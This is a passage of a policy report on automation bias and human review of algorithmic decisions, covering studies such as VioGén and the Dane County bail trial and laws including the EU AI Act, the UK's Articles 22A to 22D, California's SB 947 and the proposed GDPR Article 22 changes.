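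The experiment cannot show what effect the explanations had, because everyone who had software also had explanations. But it shows that people can know about a bias, both in general and in the case before them, and still let it affect their decisions. Money may have been one reason, since most participants would have earned more by always following either version of the software. In later interviews with 13 participants, the professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

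The professionals' own preferences for a gender or nationality affected their choices equally in all three groups. Reviewers therefore still acted on their prejudices when the software was fair, and their review did not cancel out the bias in unfair software.

University of Washington researchers found a similar effect for race, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. They asked 528 people to screen applicants for 16 kinds of job using simulated AI recommendations. The participants mirrored the racial bias in the recommendations, even when it was moderate.

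### How often officials override software

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a violent partner will attack a woman again. Officers may change the risk score, which affects what protection she receives. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit by a Spanish research group, found that officers kept the automatic score in 95 per cent of cases. Eticas (2024) traces that figure to a 2014 study, but Spanish officials have since given journalists about the same number, according to a New York Times report in the AI Incident Database.

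The same report describes a judicial review of 98 cases in which men had killed women whom VioGén had assessed. The system had scored 55 of the women as at negligible or low risk, so the scores missed many women in great danger. The review did not cover the many other women with low scores, so we can't infer from it how many of the 55 a more careful officer would have identified. The women themselves could often have told the officer that their score was too low if they had known it, but Eticas found that only 35 per cent of women did.

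As with the Durham officers, frequent agreement does not prove automation bias. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that measured how far a risk tool changed a judge's decisions about whether people under arrest must pay cash bail to go free. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history and helps to produce a recommendation. The researchers chose at random in which of 1,891 cases the judge would see the recommendation.

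The judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation in about 75.5 per cent of cases when the judge saw it and about 70 per cent when the judge did not, so the tool changed far fewer decisions than the agreement rate alone would suggest. It did not make the decisions more accurate. Following it in every case would have led to more errors than letting the judge decide alone, mostly by imposing bail on people who would not have reoffended. The tool's formula is public, unlike that of COMPAS in the *Loomis* case, but the trial did not compare it with a tool whose formula was secret, so it cannot show what effect publishing the formula had.

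To interpret VioGén's 95 per cent figure, the Spanish police would need a similar comparison, in which officers assess some cases before they see the score.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider research that American judges often override risk tools and that there is little evidence of over-reliance. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence declined over time. But judges may be unusual, because they are used to deciding for themselves and a manager can't order them to follow a score. The Polish job centre advisers had much less freedom.

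One American study of 62 judges found that some did better than the algorithm when they departed from it, but others did not. The more successful judges seemed to respond to relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The less successful ones were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although having such an address was a weak predictor of misconduct.

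Information from outside the software also seems to have helped workers at an American child protection hotline. A technical fault made their screening tool show the wrong risk score for some calls, and the workers followed its recommendation less often in those cases. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records. This is some of the best evidence that human review can work in practice, and the review depended more on knowledge of the case than on an explanation of the model.

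### Green's criticism of oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. He argued that most of them rely on people to recognise when an algorithm is wrong, which research suggests people do badly. The policies also make flawed algorithms appear legitimate without making them safer. A government can adopt such an algorithm because someone will supervise it, and then blame that person when it fails.

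Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it.

The EDPS later made a similar criticism by listing mistaken assumptions about oversight, including these:

- **The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected.** In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal.
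- **The system will hand unusual cases to a person.** It may not recognise that a case is unusual, or may have no way of passing it on.
- **Automation does not influence human judgement.** In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists examined 50 mammograms with an AI's suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong.
- **A decision is not automated if a person supervises it.** A person who accepts an output because a machine produced it adds nothing to the decision.
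- **The operator has the authority to disagree.** When a British regulator used an algorithm to set exam grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied it.
- **People and machines work better together.** Boeing expected pilots to handle the situations that its 737 MAX flight software could not, but poor training and limited information about the software contributed to two fatal crashes.

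The examples from cars and aircraft are less relevant to office decisions, because a driver or pilot may have only seconds to react. The radiologists are a closer comparison, because they had long professional training and time to look at each image, but wrong advice still made them less accurate.

Some of Green's critics would attribute these failures to working conditions. Barot's review supports them on time pressure, finding that people who have to decide very quickly tend to follow the software. It also finds that responsibility matters. Staff are safer agreeing with the software if their employer blames it for errors they accept but blames them for errors they make by overriding it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) likewise argues that researchers have neglected how organisations design the reviewer's job.

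The evidence for training is more mixed. Barot describes a study in which psychiatric clinicians chose treatments for fictitious patients with recommendations from software. Clinicians more familiar with such software followed its recommendations less often, whether right or wrong. Training that only makes people more sceptical could have the same effect. Feedback may be more useful, because reviewers who learn which of their overrides were mistaken can change how they work. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

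Better explanations may help too. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites studies in which people recognised unreliable advice more easily when the software showed how uncertain its advice was. An explanation of that uncertainty could, for example, show a benefits official that two income records conflict, giving her something specific to investigate. A manager can also ask her to write down her own view before she sees the software's recommendation, as in Buçinca's experiment, although this takes more time.

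Which cases reach the reviewer also matters, as *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out in a discussion of AI in public services. Even an excellent reviewer cannot correct a wrong refusal that the software never sends her.

These replies are compatible with Green's proposal. An agency that believes training or better explanations will solve the problem could prove it before adopting the system. It could mix cases with known errors into the reviewers' normal work and count how many they catch. Airports do something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into baggage scans. If the reviewers catch few errors even with enough time and information, the agency has good reason not to rely on them.

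Such a test requires agreement about what counts as an error. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* gives the example of hiring software whose developer and user disagree about what is fair. A recruiter who accepts the software's recommendation may be wrong by one standard and right by the other. A court would then struggle to establish that automation bias had distorted her decision, and would probably need expert testimony.

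Another defence of oversight is that it has purposes besides accuracy. *Better together*, an article on human oversight and fairness in the EU's AI Act, also connects oversight with accountability and empathy. Someone who has lost a benefit may value speaking to an official who listens and takes responsibility, even if the result stays the same. That is a good reason to provide an official, but it does not justify telling the public that the official will catch the software's mistakes.

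### Reviewers, affected people and auditors

Most of these experiments tested whether an explanation helps a reviewer judge one output at a time. The conditions were artificial, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says they are in most controlled research on oversight. For example, a participant paid a small amount to judge a stranger's car has no caseload or manager and does not have to face the seller.

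The experiments did not test whether explanations help affected people contest decisions. Ji (2026) makes a related criticism in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, that research on human control usually focuses on the professional who uses the software rather than the person subject to the decision. Affected people often know facts that reviewers lack, so results for one group may not hold for the other.

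To test whether explanations help people contest decisions, researchers would have to give people decisions based on their own data, with errors in some of the records. One group would receive an explanation and the other only a refusal. The researchers could count how many people in each group found the error, complained and obtained a correction. They would also have to count how many complained about correct decisions. Until someone runs this test, the poor results for reviewers are weak evidence against the right to an explanation that the CJEU recognised in the Dun & Bradstreet case, because the court based that right mainly on the customer's ability to contest the decision.

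Auditors use explanations differently from reviewers, comparing thousands of them to find a pattern. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) does this for software that filters job applications, using explanations of individual decisions to locate the source of unequal results. Because an auditor is not deciding whom to hire, they do not have to resist a recommendation, and they can have the same case rerun with one characteristic changed.

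The Joint Research Centre's experiment shows how much the usefulness of an explanation depends on its purpose. The minus signs next to "female" in the explanations did not stop recruiters and lenders from favouring men. An auditor who collected the same explanations from a few dozen cases would see that the software marked women down, and could tell the employer to remove gender from the model before anyone else used it.

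## Statutes that define the human's part

Ben Green proposes requiring public bodies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Recent laws in the European Union, the United Kingdom and California require less. They define the reviewer's role in varying detail, but none requires an organisation to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

The laws differ in when they require a human, what that human must know and be able to do, and what the affected person has a right to learn.

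| | When the law requires a human | What the human must know and be able to do | What the affected person can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Before the decision, unless an exception applies; under the contract and consent exceptions, afterwards on request | The article does not say; official guidelines require authority and competence | The logic of a solely automated decision |
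| EU AI Act | Whenever a high-risk system is in use | Understand its limits, interpret its output and override it | That the system was used and, on request, its role in the decision |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Afterwards, on request; beforehand mainly where sensitive data are involved | The articles require only that the involvement be "meaningful" | Information about the decision, if no human had a meaningful part in it |
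| California, SB 947 | Before an employer disciplines or dismisses someone mainly because of software | Corroborate the output | That software was the main basis and, on request, which of the employee's data it used |

Italy's Law 132/2025 is the strictest about when a human must take part, because it requires a person to make every decision for which a public body uses AI.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Most of the duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists the main uses that count as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring, welfare benefits and parts of policing, migration control and the courts.

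Under Article 13, the provider must make a high-risk system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm. Where appropriate, the instructions must also state how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

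Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system.

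A reviewer needs the kind of information that Article 13 makthe provider supply to understand a system's limits or interpret its output. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the three articles turn much of the general argument about oversight and disclosure into legal duties.

Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring model, and the provider's instructions state that it wrongly rejects self-employed applicants three times as often as employed applicants. A bank employee who knows this can ask a self-employed applicant for recent accounts before confirming a refusal. If the bank never shows her the instructions, the provider has done its part, but the bank has probably failed to give her the support that Article 26 requires.

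The employee may still not know why this applicant scored badly. The provider has to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so the Act does not exclude a model just because it cannot explain individual results. Courts will have to decide whether a reviewer can correctly interpret a score that comes with good accuracy figures but no explanation.

The duty to keep reviewers aware of automation bias may achieve little. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, recruiters and lenders followed discriminatory software even though the researchers had warned them about it. For remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, Article 14 relies less on awareness and requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police and border authorities from this rule if they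 consider it disproportionate.

Deployers that use a high-risk system listed in Annex III to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people. Under Article 86, someone who is significantly affected by such a decision and believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

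This right still applies when a human makes the final decision. In the 2023 Amsterdam case about Uber drivers, the driver Uber interviewed lost his right to information about the software because the interview made human involvement plausible. Article 86 could help someone in his position, since decisions to end a working relationship are on the high-risk list, but only if the fraud software was more than a set of rules written by people.

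Article 86 may also require less detail than the GDPR. An employer could explain that a score contributed to a dismissal alongside two customer complaints, without explaining how the software calculated the score. If the decision is solely automated, the person can rely on the fuller right that the CJEU recognised in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

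### The high-risk class and the delay

Human involvement could still affect whether a system counts as high-risk. The AI Act exempts a listed system from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. A company might therefore argue that its software does not materially influence decisions because an employee approves each one. In draft guidance on classification, the European Commission took the position that human involvement does not exempt a system if the person cannot overturn its output.

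The guidance rules out the easiest version of that argument. A listed system always counts as high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates things such as their work performance, finances or behaviour. Most software that scores job applicants or borrowers does this, so giving employees the power to overturn its outputs would not remove the provider's duties, however often they used that power.

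These rules do not apply yet. An amendment to the AI Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before most of the high-risk rules were due to take effect. According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the rules for systems listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products from 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on the same high-risk class, so people probably won't be able to use it before December 2027. Until then, if an employee refuses a European's application based on a score, the applicant must rely mainly on the GDPR and on the argument that the score itself was the decision.

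### The United Kingdom's Articles 22A to 22D

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since amended it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which generally prohibited solely automated decisions, with four articles that generally allow them but require safeguards. The new articles have been in force since 5 February 2026. A British lender can now use software alone to refuse loans without relying on one of the old exceptions.

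Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The EU has a similar test, but it comes from guidelines and case law. Anyone applying the British test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. If an employee refuses a loan almost entirely because of a score, the lender will find it harder to show that her involvement was meaningful. But the article does not mention her authority, training, the time she had or what she knew about the score.

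Article 22B keeps tighter limits on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. Organisations may use such data in a solely automated decision only with explicit consent, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The article also bars organisations from taking solely automated decisions on the basis of "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal ground for purposes such as preventing crime.

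For every solely automated decision with a significant effect, Article 22C requires the organisation to:

- give the person information about the decision;
- let the person make representations about it;
- let the person obtain human intervention;
- let the person contest it.

None of the four safeguards applies once a human has had a meaningful part in the decision. The person still has general data protection rights, such as the right to get a copy of their data and have mistakes corrected, and anti-discrimination law still applies. A person refused by a public authority can also seek judicial review, where the *Tameside* duty may help.

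A meaningful review before the decision is a reasonable ground for not requiring human intervention afterwards, but not for removing the other safeguards. A careful employee may study an application without learning that a debt on the applicant's record belongs to a former flatmate. The applicant could tell her, but only if he knew that the debt had counted against him, and the British statute treats her review as a substitute for giving him that information.

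The new articles also leave lenders a reason to add reviewers for appearance's sake. If 60 of 1,000 refused customers ask for human intervention and each case takes 20 minutes, the reviews take 20 hours. Having someone approve all 1,000 refusals beforehand, at 30 seconds each, takes about 8 hours. Such approvals shouldn't count as meaningful human involvement, but a customer who never hears about the software is unlikely to challenge them.

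Article 22D lets ministers, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that define which kinds of human involvement are meaningful. They could require that reviewers have access to error rates and enough time for each case. Ministers could also declare that a light check is enough, which would remove the safeguards from everyone whose case received one.

Even where Article 22C applies, it does not specify what information the person must receive about a decision. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling would supply an answer, but it does not bind British courts, though they may take it into account.

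### Sole and primary reliance in California

California's SB 947 applies to employers that use software to help discipline or dismiss employees. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in 2025 (Crowell & Moring, *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")*, 2026). He signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The California State Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States.

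The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation. It regulates three degrees of reliance differently:

- An employer may not rely *solely* on such software to discipline or dismiss someone.
- An employer that relies *primarily* on an output must have a human corroborate the decision, and must notify the employee.
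- An employer that gives the output less weight has neither of these duties.

The act does not define "solely" or "primarily". Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a packer because her scanner was idle for 90 minutes. If the company sends the dismissal letter without further inquiry, it has relied solely on the software. If a manager looks into the recommendation, finds support for it and dismisses her mainly for that reason, the company has relied primarily on the software. If the manager was already dismissing her for theft, and the idle time only confirmed a low opinion of her, the company probably did not rely primarily on the software.

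To corroborate a decision, the reviewer may use the data behind the output or other relevant information. The act's examples include a supervisor's evaluation, the employee's personnel file and work samples, and witness interviews. If the employer can't corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The reviewer's conclusion therefore has legal force, whereas managers in the Polish job centres could discourage advisers from disagreeing with the algorithm.

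The act's weak point is that checking the data behind the output can be enough to comply. The warehouse manager could open the scanner log, find the 90-minute gap and treat the recommendation as confirmed. The log would not show that the packer had spent the time helping an injured colleague. Suppose that, of 100 wrong recommendations, the software caused 30 by misreading accurate records, and the other 70 came from records that were wrong or incomplete. A reviewer who only rereads the records can catch at most 30. She might catch more by speaking to witnesses or the workers concerned, but the act does not require this.

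The word "corroborate" also implies that the reviewer should look for support. A manager who searches a long personnel file for something that fits a recommendation will often find it, just as a judge who sees a high risk score can usually find independent reasons for a longer sentence. An employer could reduce this risk by asking the reviewer to also record evidence against the recommendation.

The act does not require the reviewer to have any training or to know how often the software is wrong. Separate regulations from the California Privacy Protection Agency, which cover many larger businesses from January 2027, count human involvement only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. SB 947 leaves those regulations in force.

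An employer that relies primarily on software to dismiss an employee must give her a separate written notice when she learns of the decision. In it, the employer must disclose that it relied primarily on the software and that a human corroborated the output, and must identify whom she can contact. On request, the employer must also give her a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the software used. The packer could therefore discover the 90 minutes of idle time and explain them, but only after losing her job. Like Loomis, she could check the inputs but not the calculation, so she would not learn how the software weighed the idle time against her years of good work.

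SB 947 deals more directly with the problem of proof. Once someone has shown that an employer used software for a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules on corroboration and notice. However, the employee receives a notice only if the employer admits to primary reliance. An employer that wrongly denies it may never have to prove anything unless a colleague or an investigator reveals that it used the software.

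The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the act, but it does not expressly let employees sue. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If each dismissal counted as one violation, an employer that wrongly dismissed 200 people would owe $100,000 in civil penalties. A court can also award punitive damages and lawyers' fees. A collective agreement can waive the act if the waiver is explicit and the agreement protects workers from algorithmic management in other ways.

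The act's rule on proof mentions "deactivation", which suggests that its drafters had drivers like Uber's in mind. But the act's main duties protect employees, and California law generally treats app-based drivers as independent contractors. Drivers would probably have to show that they were employees to benefit from those duties.

### The proposal to change Article 22 of the GDPR

The European Commission proposed its own change to Article 22 on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The change would reword the right at the start of the article as a rule that organisations may take solely automated decisions only under the three existing exceptions.

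The important change is to the exception for decisions that are necessary for a contract. The Commission would let a company rely on it "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". Under the present text, a bank's customer can argue that automation is not necessary if employees could have assessed her application. The new wording would defeat that argument. The bank would still have to show that it needed to assess her credit for the contract, and she would keep the rights to human intervention, to express her view and to contest the decision.

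EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to have removed the changes to Article 22 from its first draft. EDRi welcomed this. As the drafts developed, business groups objected that the Council was weakening the reform as a whole.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, two weeks after an earlier attempt had failed. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 179-page text that also covers cookies, pseudonymised data and security incident reporting. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). If the position still leaves out the Commission's rewording of Article 22, as the February draft appeared to, the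 Council will start the talks from the article's present wording.

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that the member states' position would make it easier for companies to refuse unfounded or excessive requests for access to personal data. This could also affect explanations, because people use the right of access in Article 15 to ask how an automated decision was made. The Commission had wanted to let companies refuse requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. Uber's drivers asked for information partly to get their work back, so a company might call a request like theirs abusive. Even if the right to contest a decision under Article 22 stays the same, a customer may be unable to use it if the company can refuse to tell her what counted against her.

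The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position, and talks with the Council cannot begin until it does. In June 2026, a joint draft report by its civil liberties and industry committees largely kept an earlier committee draft's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments, and Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original wording.

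### Business groups and civil-rights groups

Business groups mostly defend the Digital Omnibus as a whole. BSA's *Joint Industry Statement*, signed by several technology associations, argues that overlapping and often contradictory rules create unnecessary costs and hold back innovation. FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026) urges the Council to take its time rather than put speed ahead of competitiveness. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complains that the Council's drafts shorten the articles but lengthen the recitals, which leaves more to the regulators whose strict readings made reform necessary.

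That last complaint is partly justified for Article 22. Its text does not settle whether an online lender may legally automate a decision that a person could have made, so lenders depend on how each authority interprets "necessary". The Commission's wording would give them a clear answer.

EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions and describes the Commission's proposal as an attempt to weaken it. If companies could treat automation as necessary whenever they needed to assess someone for a contract, the necessity requirement would no longer protect people from decisions made without a human. People could still request human intervention, but it can come too late. An energy supplier refused one Austrian man within a minute, and he had signed a more expensive contract before anyone reviewed his case.

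noyb's *AI* (2026) attacks the Council's October position for a different reason, arguing that it creates large loopholes for companies that use personal data for AI. A company could then find it easier to train a scoring model on people's data, whatever happens to their right to contest the scores.

The Commission's change could, however, lead to more explanations. A bank that may openly automate its refusals has less reason to use uninformed reviewers, and without them it would have to give every refused customer the Article 22 safeguards. The United Kingdom has already relaxed its limits on fully automated decisions, but British organisations can still avoid the safeguards by giving a human a meaningful part. Organisations in the EU could do the same unless the EU also extended the right to an explanation to decisions in which a person took part, as Article 86 of the AI Act will do for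 high-risk systems.

Neither the Commission's proposal nor the current Article 22 of the GDPR specifies what a reviewer must know. The Dutch authority's draft guidance on meaningful human intervention is meant to fill part of that gap, but it is not binding. EU lawmakers could write the tests from Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act into the GDPR, so that a person counted as involved only if she could interpret the output and had the authority to reject it. Companies would then have to give reviewers the information they need to interpret the output before relying on their involvement to avoid Article 22.
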